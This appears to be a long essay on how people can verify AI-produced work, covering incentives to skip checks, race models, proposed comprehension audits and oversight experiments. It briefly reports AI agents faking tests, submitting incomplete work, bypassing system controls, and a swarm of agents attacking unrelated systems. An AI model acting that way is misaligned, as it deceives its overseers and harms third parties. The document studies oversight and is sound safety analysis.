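In mathematics, people can often state exactly what they want, but for most other work they have no complete specification to check against. Software is somewhere in between. kirancodes.me describes a test of a file-compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The main guarantee was that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original. The test found no errors in the code that the proofs covered, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One let an attacker make the program stop working, because nobody had written a requirement that ruled this out. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs had assumed was correct.

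Many programs have no central guarantee of this kind. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging website written entirely in Lean. It would be hard to write down everything that makes a blogging website good, so the developer aimed to pass a standard set of tests, such as whether the server returns the right data and whether the pages work in a browser. Lean verifies only a few of the site's properties. The rest is ordinary programming, and a user could still find the site slow or confusing.

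In fields that depend on observation, a certificate can cover only part of an argument. Fukui points out that a computer can rerun a medical study's analysis but can't determine whether the study measured what it was supposed to. Similarly, an AI system could prove that the stresses in a mathematical model of the county's bridge stay within safe limits when forty-ton trucks cross it. The proof wouldn't show that the contractor used the right steel or that the soil survey was accurate, so the engineer would have to check those things in other ways.

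Alignment research has the same problem in a more serious form. Developers could prove that a program trains an AI model exactly as specified, but they have no formal definition of a model that reliably does what people intend. Until someone writes a definition that others accept, developers cannot state alignment as a theorem for a kernel to check.

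## Why competition might lead people to pretend they understand

When no certificate is available, somebody has to vouch for an AI system's work, and during an intelligence explosion that person may not understand it. Competition gives people reasons to vouch for it anyway. Checking takes time and money, so a company that skips it can release its product before its rivals. Customers and regulators usually can't tell whether anyone checked. A company that admits nobody there understands its product may lose sales, and an engineer who admits it may lose status.

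Suppose a firm sells bridge designs that an AI system produces. The firm skips checks openly if it tells the county that no engineer has examined the design, and silently if it delivers the drawings and lets the county assume that someone has. Its chief engineer feigns understanding by claiming to be able to explain why the bridge stands while knowing they can't. (An engineer who sincerely overrates their grasp of the design is mistaken, which calls for a different remedy.) Time pressure alone can explain why a firm skips checks openly, but pretending makes sense only if honesty would put the firm at a disadvantage and outsiders are unlikely to find out. A firm can also feign understanding of work it has checked thoroughly, such as a bridge that has passed every load test although nobody knows why it stands.

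### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms race to sell the same AI-designed product. The first to ship wins 100, unless its product fails. Checked products fail 2% of the time and unchecked products 20%. If both firms check, each has an even chance of shipping first, so each can expect 49. If only one skips the checks, it always ships first and can expect 80, while its rival gets nothing. If both skip, each can expect 40. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by skipping whatever the other does, so both skip and end up with 40 instead of 49.

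The model can also include a loss, L, that a firm bears if the product it ships fails, such as damages or the cost of a recall.

| A firm's expected payoff | L = 0 | L = 200 | L = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms check | 49 | 47 | 44 |
| It skips and its rival checks | 80 | 40 | −20 |
| It checks and its rival skips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both firms skip | 40 | 20 | −10 |

If its rival checks, a firm earns 80 − 0.2L by skipping and 49 − 0.01L by checking, so skipping is better when L is below about 163. If its rival skips, the firm earns 40 − 0.1L by skipping and 0 by checking, so skipping is better when L is below 400. Both firms therefore skip when L is below about 163, and both check when it is above 400. When L is between 163 and 400, each firm does best by copying the other. At L = 200, two firms that both check have no reason to stop, but if both skip, neither gains by checking alone,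 even though each would earn more than twice as much if both checked.

L includes only the harm that the firm pays for. If a failure does 1,000 of damage and the firm pays for a tenth of it, L is 100 and the firm still skips the checks.

The result also depends on how much time checking takes. If a firm that skipped had only a 55% chance of beating one that checked, checking would be better even with no liability. A firm would earn 49 by checking and 44 by skipping if its rival checked, and about 44 by checking and 40 by skipping if its rival skipped. Faster checks can therefore partly substitute for heavier penalties. Lean users certified the Riemann proof a day after its release, so a rival would have gained little by skipping that step. Redoing the soil survey for a bridge would take much longer.

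### When lying pays better than admitting

Neither firm in that game has to lie, because the buyer takes whichever product arrives first. Lying becomes useful when buyers care about checking. Suppose a working product is worth 100 to a buyer and a failed one is worth nothing. The buyer would pay up to 98 for checked work and 80 for unchecked work, a discount of 18. A firm that has skipped the checks does better by claiming to have done them if

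chance of exposure × penalty < discount.

If the chance of exposure is 10%, lying is worthwhile unless the penalty is at least 180. If the chance is 1%, the penalty has to be ten times as large.

Firms can also profit by staying silent about whether they checked their products. Suppose a checked product is worth 98 to buyers and an unchecked one 80. If buyers know that half the products have been checked but can't tell which, they will pay the average, 89. If checking costs 12, a careful firm keeps 77 and a careless one keeps 89, so careful firms stop checking or leave the market. Buyers notice, and the price drops to 80. Checking disappears even though it added 18 of value at a cost of 12. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this kind of market for AI work, with cheap unaudited products driving out good ones.

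Feigned understanding is probably harder to expose than a false claim to have run a test. A real test leaves records that an investigator can ask to see. But a bridge collapse wouldn't prove that the engineer had only pretended to understand the design, because engineers who understand their designs sometimes make mistakes too. To find out, someone would have to question the engineer closely, preferably before the bridge opened.

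### Racing to the precipice

In the two-firm game, a failure hurts only the firm that ships. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which a failure is a disaster for everyone.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ. It chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins the race, and its AI works safely with probability *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e* measures enmity, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team can gain by taking fewer precautions.

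Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and *e* is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
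| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team's low safety harms it only if it wins, and each team wins less often when there are more of them, so each has less reason to be cautious. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Reducing enmity (*e*) always helps. With five teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, halving *e* cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

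More surprisingly, information about capabilities can increase the danger. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but one that sees a rival close behind will cut back on safety to stay in front. But Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is low and skill matters little, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

Their model also leaves out luck, since the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, gave the weaker side a chance. In their version, the probability that the first of two states wins is

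exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' scores and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, and more than 99% if *m* is 50. Making capabilities public turned out to be riskier than keeping them private only when small leads were highly decisive. In other races it was safer, because states often learned that they were far apart and competed less. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. In that race, ignorance about a rival's progress added to the pressure.

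Both models deal with information about capability. They don't show that it is dangerous to reveal whether a company has checked its work, and the two-firm game suggests the opposite, because when L is between 163 and 400, a firm that can see its rival checking has good reason to check as well. The teams in these models also never lie, so while the models help explain why people might skip checks, explaining why they would pretend to understand requires further assumptions.

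People may also respond to risk differently from the teams in a model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum that varied between groups. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, or when they had fallen behind, though these patterns came from exploratory analysis. If companies behave similarly, raising penalties may achieve less than the two-firm game predicts unless companies can also see their rivals being careful.

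### Why people may check a shrinking share of AI work

Catalini and colleagues argue that even companies that want to check AI work will be able to afford it for a smaller and smaller share. They compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify it. More computing power keeps lowering the first cost. They write the second as

cost of verifying = wage × time until errors show ÷ experience.

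A programmer may learn of an error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn that a decision was bad. Until then, someone is responsible for a mistake that nobody has found. Experience makes verification cheaper because an expert can often foresee a problem without waiting for it to happen. A company verifies a task only if it can afford to.

Suppose an economy has 100 kinds of task, and companies can afford to verify 40 of them. At first AI can do 50 kinds cheaply, and companies can afford to verify 30 of those, or 60%. Once AI can do all 100 cheaply, the share falls to 40%. Companies then check 40 kinds of AI work instead of 30, but leave 60 unchecked instead of 20.

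The number of tasks that people can afford to verify may also fall. Experts gain much of their experience from routine work early in their careers, and companies hand that work to AI. In the simplest version of the model, long-run experience is proportional to the time people spend on such work and on deliberate practice. If that time halves, experience eventually halves and verifying each task costs twice as much at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Hiring better experts may not solve the problem, because their higher wages can outweigh the time they save. Their corrections also become training data, which helps AI take over more of the work.

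Catalini and colleagues write at one point that the verifiable share is forced to zero, but in their core model it levels off at the fraction of tasks that people can afford to verify. That fraction could grow if better monitoring tools revealed errors sooner or if simulated practice replaced lost experience. They also accept that people can safely use work they don't understand when its results are easy to check, as with mathematical proofs.

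Companies could try to close the gap by having AI systems check each other. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence if the author and the reviewer have the same blind spots. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI-written designs have serious flaws. A reviewer that catches 90 of them leaves 10 flawed designs among the 910 it approves, or about 1%. A reviewer with the same training as the author might catch only 40, leaving 60 flawed designs among the 960 it approves, or about 6%. Either way, the company can truthfully report that it reviewed every design. Its managers may sincerely believe that the designs are safe, so they aren't pretending to understand, but the county would still be misled. Catalini and colleagues assume that the shared errors are large, and experiments would be needed to measure them.

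### Why experts avoid saying "I don't know"

A company decides whether to lie to buyers, but the person who has to admit confusion is usually an employee or adviser with a reputation to protect. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) models an expert who cares only about looking competent. In the model, some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Competent experts know the answers to all the others, and incompetent experts know none of them.

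Suppose half of experts are competent and half of questions are answerable, but only by competent experts. If everyone were honest, incompetent experts would always say "I don't know" and competent ones would say it half the time, so an expert who said it would have a one-in-three chance of being competent. Now suppose an expert guessed instead, and the client later learned the right answer. A correct guess would convince the client that the expert was competent. A wrong guess would show only that the expert hadn't known, so the client would still put the chance of competence at one in three. Guessing could therefore improve an expert's reputation and couldn't hurt it more than admitting ignorance would, so experts would stop being honest. Checking whether their predictions come true is not enough to prevent this.

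Backus and Little found that experts can be more willing to admit uncertainty if the client learns afterwards whether the question was answerable. A competent expert can recognize an impossible question and expects the review to confirm that it was impossible. An incompetent expert can't tell, and risks confidently answering a question that nobody could have answered. For full honesty, the expert must also care at least a little about the decision, or the client must learn the right answer too. One way to arrange such a review is to have other experts manage the experts. In the bridge example, the county engineer could more safely admit to not understanding the design if independent engineers were going to report that nobody could have followed it.

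Without such a review, clients may reward confidence directly. Backus and Little quote a story from Michael Lewis's book *The Undoing Project*, in which interviewers at the consulting firm McKinsey told Daryl Morey, a job applicant, that he wasn't certain enough in his opinions. When he replied that this was because he wasn't certain, they objected that clients were paying $500,000 a year.

### When everyone thinks the others understand

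A group can act as though it understands something without anyone telling a lie. This can happen through what social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group share a mistaken belief about what the others think, feel or do. The idea goes back to the psychologist Floyd Allport, whose student Daniel Katz did an early study of white fraternity members who mostly voted to exclude racial minorities. Most said privately that they didn't object to admitting them, but believed that most other members did. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a research review, includes a version that fits confusion well, in which nobody in the group is sure but each member thinks all the others are.

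*When Social Comparison Goes Awry* (Miller and McFarland, 2024) describes a professor who pauses during a difficult lecture to ask for questions. The students are lost, but none of them raise a hand because they don't want to look foolish. Each student knows they are silent out of embarrassment but assumes the others are silent because they understand.

Six engineers reviewing an AI system's bridge design could each wrongly infer from the others' silence that somebody understands it. Suppose none of them can follow the design, and each has only a 10% chance of saying so. The chance that all six keep quiet is 53%. But if each engineer thinks a confused colleague would speak up half the time, they would expect only about a 3% chance of hearing nothing from five confused colleagues. The silence would therefore seem like strong evidence that somebody understands, and the minutes would record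 no objections.

This can also happen between companies, for a different reason. People in a large group can't observe everyone, so they judge the group by its most visible members, who may not be typical. If the executives who talk most about their AI systems are also the most confident, engineers elsewhere may conclude that only their own company is confused. Competition makes this worse by giving companies a reason to keep their doubts private.

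People who are pretending may even attack those who don't. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) reports laboratory experiments in which people who had gone along with a group under pressure then publicly criticized the one person who hadn't. But Kim and Zuckerman Sivan point out in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* (2017) that audiences are often alert to people who criticize others to hide their own pretence, so an engineer who mocks a colleague's question may raise suspicion.

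Pluralistic ignorance is in one way easier to fix than deliberate deception. If all six engineers privately wrote down how much of the design they could explain, they would discover that they were all confused. A firm that was lying to win a contract already knows the truth, so it would need some other reason to reveal it.

### What could keep people honest

The argument that pretense will be widespread assumes that honesty puts people at a disadvantage and that lies are rarely exposed. Institutions can change both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can all keep competition from reducing safety.

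Liability raises L. Catalini and colleagues expect that if companies had to pay for failures, some would compete by selling insured results. Those companies would then have a commercial reason to check which work was safe enough to insure. But a company can't lose more than it has, so a startup with assets of 120 has an L of at most 120, however much a court awards. In the two-firm game, it would still skip the checks. Liability also works poorly when the harm appears decades later, and it can't deter a disaster that leaves nobody to sue.

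Rewards for exposing errors can deter lying by raising the chance of getting caught. With a 10% chance of exposure, it took a penalty of 180 to make lying unprofitable. If rivals, journalists or employees had enough incentive to raise that chance to 50% by looking for false claims, a penalty of 36 would be enough. A company that expects to sell many more products also has more to lose from being caught than one making its last sale. This protection is weaker in a race for a single enormous prize, because the winner may not need anyone's trust afterwards.

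*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the claim that racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too. If so, the payoffs may not form a prisoner's dilemma. In the two-firm game, the 80 that tempts a firm to skip checking is available only if the other firm keeps checking.

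Professional standards also matter. Backus and Little observe that concern for reputation, which pushes consultants to sound certain, makes many academics deliberately cautious. Other academics can often tell when a colleague has overclaimed, and they get credit for pointing it out. Mathematicians especially value understanding, and when Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he said he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics surrounding it. His admission barely weakened the case for the theorem, because anyone could run the proof through a checker. If an engineer said the same about a bridge, the county would lose one of its main reasons to trust the design.

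## The case for stopping work that people no longer understand

Some people think an admission like that should halt the work, at least when the work is building more capable AI. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Beijing. It called for a rule that people must explicitly approve and take part whenever an AI system copies or improves itself. The rule doesn't specify what the person giving approval has to know, so an engineer who approved 300 changes in a morning without understanding them would arguably comply with it.

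Bodkin and colleagues would let a company continue a piece of AI research only if the people responsible could show that they understood it.

### Why approval might not be enough

People can sometimes sensibly approve work they don't understand, as when a bridge passes its load test, but AI research has fewer tests that good. Suppose an AI agent changes how a company filters the training data for its next model, and accidentally removes most examples of refusing dangerous requests. The new model might still pass every test the company runs. Someone who understood the change could have stopped it at almost no cost. If the problem is discovered later, the company has to train the model again at great expense, and Bodkin and colleagues warn that some flaws of this kind may be undetectable.

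A reviewer who doesn't know what an agent did is also less likely to notice that it cheated. AI agents have turned in incomplete work, faked tests and bypassed the controls on the systems they were using. Even an honest agent may have received the wrong instructions, and only a person who knows both what the team wanted and what the agent built will spot the mismatch.

Lin and colleagues (2026), whose proposal Bodkin and colleagues build on, warn that as companies automate more, people oversee the work less closely, and at some point understand too little to oversee it meaningfully. They call the minimum understanding needed the cognitive integrity threshold. A reviewer who had fallen below it would still sign the forms, but would approve bad work about as readily as good. Lin and colleagues suggest testing people regularly without AI assistance, and having institutions step in when people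 fall short.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that this leaves open how to apply the threshold inside an AI company and what has to stop when a team falls below it. Setting a useful limit may be difficult. In a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), one said of limits on automated AI research that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. A vague rule is hard to enforce, but a company can satisfy a precise one, such as a minimum number of review comments, without anyone understanding the work any better.

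### How a comprehension audit would work

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a thesis-style defense called a comprehension audit. Each audit covers one contribution, meaning a piece of research that a person or team is accountable for and that changes the company's products or beliefs. A contribution could be a finished experiment or a new dataset, and it might include hundreds of code changes and hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

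The auditors would preferably come from outside the company but work inside it for months, with access to its code and plans. They would pick some contributions at random and others because they were important or showed signs of careless review. They would study each one without telling the team, then call a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes at short notice. Team members could use AI to find and display files, but not to analyze anything or compose answers. They would also have to say if they had learned something only after approving the work, because the audit is about what they understood when they approved it.

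The required depth depends on the subject:

| Subject of the question | Understanding required | An answer that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Design, what the code does, how the team worked | Deep | Nobody can explain why the team made a major design choice |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity | Nobody knows how the team arrived at its main result |
| Why the trained model behaves as it does | Whatever is normal in the industry | None, if other experts couldn't explain it either |

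No single person has to know everything, but for each important question, somebody on the team must have an adequate answer. If the only expert on an important system leaves, the others get about two months to relearn it before they have to stop building on it. Poor scientific judgment doesn't count as a failure of comprehension, so a team could pass by clearly explaining an experiment the auditors thought was a bad idea.

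A team can pass, pass conditionally or fail. A conditional pass covers gaps in less critical areas and comes with a deadline for closing them. A team fails if it has one critical gap or a pattern of poor understanding in an important area. After a failure, the company has to pause development of the contribution, and any release that depends on it, until the auditors confirm that people understand it well enough. The pause also covers internal use, which matters because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw releases it had already made. Teams could appeal, but the pause would stay in force during the appeal.

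### How many audits it takes

The auditors can't examine everything, so they rely on sampling. Suppose a fraction *f* of a company's contributions would fail. One chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *f*. If the auditors choose *n* at random and the results are independent, all of them pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

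When *f* is 25%, 16 audits give 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 98.998%, which is just short of 99%. A seventeenth raises it to 99.2%. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed for three failure rates:

| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter is a modest number for a large company, but finding one failure shows only that the company has a problem. If a company made 400 contributions in a quarter and 100 of them would fail an audit, 17 random audits would find only about four of those 100. The auditors would then have to audit more work, starting with the teams whose contributions failed.

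Passing every audit is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, all 17 audits would still pass about 17% of the time. Random audits can reveal a widespread loss of understanding with fairly little work, but they are a poor way to find the one misunderstood experiment that causes a disaster. To find that experiment, auditors would need some other clue about where to look.

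### Cramming, cost and independence

Nobody has tested the scheme. Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial in which two full-time auditors would conduct 22 audits over about three months, with no power to stop work. They estimate that it would take 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting setup. They acknowledge that if the auditors found few gaps, the trial couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the examination was too easy.

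The 150 hours are a small part of the burden audits would place on a company. Auditors might choose any contribution, so people would have to keep up with all of them. A team whose agents complete twenty contributions a month might have time to understand only five, and would then have to slow its agents down or risk failing an audit. The scheme is meant to do this, but human comprehension would then limit the speed of AI research.

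Teams might also cram for an audit. The short notice, the follow-up questions and the search for records of what people knew when they approved the work are meant to prevent this. Someone who crams successfully does end up understanding the contribution, so the main harm is that the measured failure rate will be too low for the contributions the auditors didn't choose, which nobody crammed for. If half of the teams that should fail passed by cramming, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and the auditors would need 35 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of finding a failure.

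Auditors who depend on a company for money or access have reasons to be lenient, and few people have the expertise to do the job. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a legal requirement under which companies couldn't choose their own auditors. They also want failures kept out of performance reviews, because people who fear punishment are more likely to hide what they don't know.

### Approving decisions instead of changes

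Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, accepts that people won't be able to read every change once AI agents outpace them, and proposes that they instead approve shorter documents called decisions and contracts. A decision records a choice and the reasons for it. A contract describes what one part of a program can expect from another, such as whether a time is in seconds or milliseconds. Automatic checks called gates would compare every change with the approved documents.

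In one of Gholinejad's invented examples, a company decides not to store prices on its customers' devices. Months later, someone asks an agent to speed up the product, and the agent does so by storing prices on those devices. The change works and passes its tests, so a reviewer who didn't know about the decision would probably approve it. A gate would detect the conflict, and the company would have to withdraw the change or record a new decision.

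A simple model shows why Gholinejad thinks reading changes is a losing strategy. Suppose each change relies on *k* pieces of recorded knowledge, and each piece has a probability *s* of being out of date. The share of changes that rely on something outdated is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. Agents make *r* changes a week, people can review *c* of them, and a reviewer catches such a problem with probability *d*. Once *r* exceeds *c*, the number that get through is

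[1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ] × (*r* − *cd*).

With Gholinejad's illustrative values of 5 for *k*, 5% for *s* and 80% for *d*, about 23% of changes rely on something outdated. A team that makes 100 changes a week and reviews them all misses about 5 such changes. If agents increase the total to 1,000 and the team still reviews 100, it misses about 208. A gate that checked all 1,000 and caught 90% of the problems would miss about 23. Not all of the missed changes would be wrong, since outdated information is sometimes harmless.

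There is some evidence that written project knowledge goes out of date. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular software projects on GitHub and found that about half had instruction files for coding agents. In the median file that named locations within the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations didn't exist, depending on the counting method. Some of the missing locations may be files that the software creates later.

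The 90% for gates is an assumption. Gholinejad has built a system of this kind but reports no measurements of whether it helps, and didn't use its gates or decision records while developing it. In the first version, an AI agent does the main review, so people still have to trust an agent's judgment. Gates also can't catch a danger that nobody thought to write down. The file-compression library that ten AI agents proved correct had a gap of this kind. An auditor who asked how the program could fail might have found it.

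Gholinejad's best argument against a comprehension requirement is that a project can always limit its agents to what people can review, but then it loses much of the benefit of faster agents. That may well be too much to give up for a blogging website, but when the project is training a more powerful AI model, the benefit would have to outweigh the risk of a flaw that nobody could find afterwards.

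### Keeping people in the research, or leaving them out

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, two researchers at Meta, would rather prevent the gap in understanding. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they argue that companies should stop aiming for AI that improves itself without people and instead build AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing problems to designing experiments and analyzing errors. Companies would write tests of how well a model collaborates and train models to do better on them, as they already do for coding.

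Supporters of stopping work that people no longer understand think this would make progress faster as well as safer. Past breakthroughs came from combining new data with new methods, and researchers often failed many times before they found the right combination. People and AI are currently good at different things. People who take part at every step would also have more chances to steer the work.

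The claim about speed is a prediction, and Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. Once people contribute little, a company that involves them in every step would fall behind one that doesn't. Taking part in the work also doesn't guarantee that people understand it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which using AI impaired developers' conceptual understanding of a programming library they were learning, so research partners might need comprehension audits too.

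At the other extreme, companies could let AI review AI and stop requiring people to follow the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a published agenda for automating AI research without human inspection and a startup, Recursive, that embraces the idea. Both acknowledge that doing this safely is an unsolved problem.

Unlike any human team, AI reviewers can read everything. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code. A company review of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them before they did harm. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is useful. But it would have missed the other two-thirds, and a study of past incidents can't measure how well it would catch flaws that have never caused one.

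Bodkin and colleagues say that until someone shows that AI review is adequate, it can't replace human understanding. Supporters of AI review could fairly reply that nobody has shown human review to be adequate either. Gholinejad objects instead that an AI reviewer working from outdated information will make the same mistakes as a human reviewer, only faster. Blind spots that AI reviewers share with AI authors would also remain a problem.

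### What Anthropic and OpenAI have said about slowing down

Stopping work has drawbacks even when people no longer understand it. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the best reason to keep building smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI. A company that stops alone would also leave the benefits and the lead to its rivals.

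In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A firm in the two-firm race behaves this way when it does best by copying its rival. Anthropic said that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which company was ahead. But nobody has a reliable way to verify a pause by several companies, since they can hide the training of an AI model far more easily than governments can hide missile silos. An agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

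In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI promises to slow or stop developing systems if it finds that it cannot safeguard them sufficiently. It had recently done so after a swarm of its agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

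Pausing one project may just shift resources to others. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of evidence that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the training work it analyzed, Astra's computing power fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the loss. If a failed audit stopped one project, a company could likewise move that project's computers and agents to another, and its staff might have just as much new work to understand as before.

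Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding its AI systems at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become widespread until companies had common safety standards, and said OpenAI would hold back on its own when necessary.

Amodei's September essay proposed slowing the growth of AI abilities without halting training. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step; the others depended on other companies and governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found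 rare agreement on safety* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also admit evaluators and didn't need to wait for legislation before addressing safety. The same report lists competition, profits and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for it to slow down. A general slowdown could protect Anthropic's lead. That gives outsiders a reason to want someone else to set the pace, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe.

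By November, Amodei was calling for laws that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still describes a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He is less enthusiastic about pausing than Anthropic was in its June statement, but the two positions are compatible because Anthropic was then describing what it would do if rivals could verify each other's pauses.

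None of these conditions covers whether a company's staff understand what its AI systems produce. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could check this, since they will have much the same access as employees. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company has asked them to.

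## What experiments show about people and weaker models judging stronger ones

Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators, who would often have to judge work by AI systems that know more about it than they do. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether debate and other AI assistance help people, or weaker AI models, with this kind of task. Assistance has helped most in quizzes about a story that the judge can't read. It has helped less when the judge could see everything the model could and lacked only knowledge or skill.

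### Testing judges without a superhuman system

Researchers can count a judge's mistakes only if they know the right answers, so they can't directly test judges on work that is beyond every expert. They can instead use sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues first tried in 2022. It needs a task at which an AI model is better than the judges but worse than experts. The judges do the task with the model's help but without the experts', and the researchers compare their answers with the experts'. If a method kept working in such tests, people might eventually trust it on tasks for which no experts exist.

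In some experiments the judge has less information than the model, usually because the researchers don't show the judge the text that the questions are about. In others the judge has less knowledge or skill. For example, the judge may be a layperson facing questions about surgery, or an older AI model judging a newer one.

A judge's score means little unless researchers know how the judge and the model would each have scored alone. For example, a judge who accepts every answer the model gives will get the same score as the model without checking any of them.

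### Whether assisted people beat the model

Bowman and colleagues gave people 100 multiple-choice exam questions, many requiring specialist knowledge. Other people had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Everyone could chat with an AI model that often made mistakes.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
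| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or untimed readers (estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

The teams did better than either the people or the model alone, but the experiment was small and made the teams' task easier. Each figure for people comes from four participants. The researchers had dropped a fifth participant from each group for scoring far above the others without help, because the design requires judges who know less than the model. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which nobody could do for a real overseer. Even when the four participants' combined confidence was at the top of the scale, only 81% of their answers to the exam questions were right.

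The teams might also have beaten the model without catching any of its mistakes. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model gets 65% of the other 70 right. If the person answers the 30 and accepts the model's answers to the rest, they will score about 75%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the exam data and found some support for this explanation. People who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, which would be odd if the gains came from cross-examining the model, though harder questions may have led to longer conversations. An advantage that depends on people knowing things the model doesn't will shrink as models improve.

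Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people had little knowledge of the subjects. They asked 192 people about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person got four questions, each with two possible answers, and the model's answer was right for exactly three of them. People scored 55% before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's answers.

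Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading them didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. Some people caught the model's mistakes by getting it to contradict itself, a technique that would fail against a system whose false claims were consistent.

More time didn't solve the problem in a second study, where 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after seeing an AI answer. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without them scored 74%, while the AI answers were again right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups had more confidence in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

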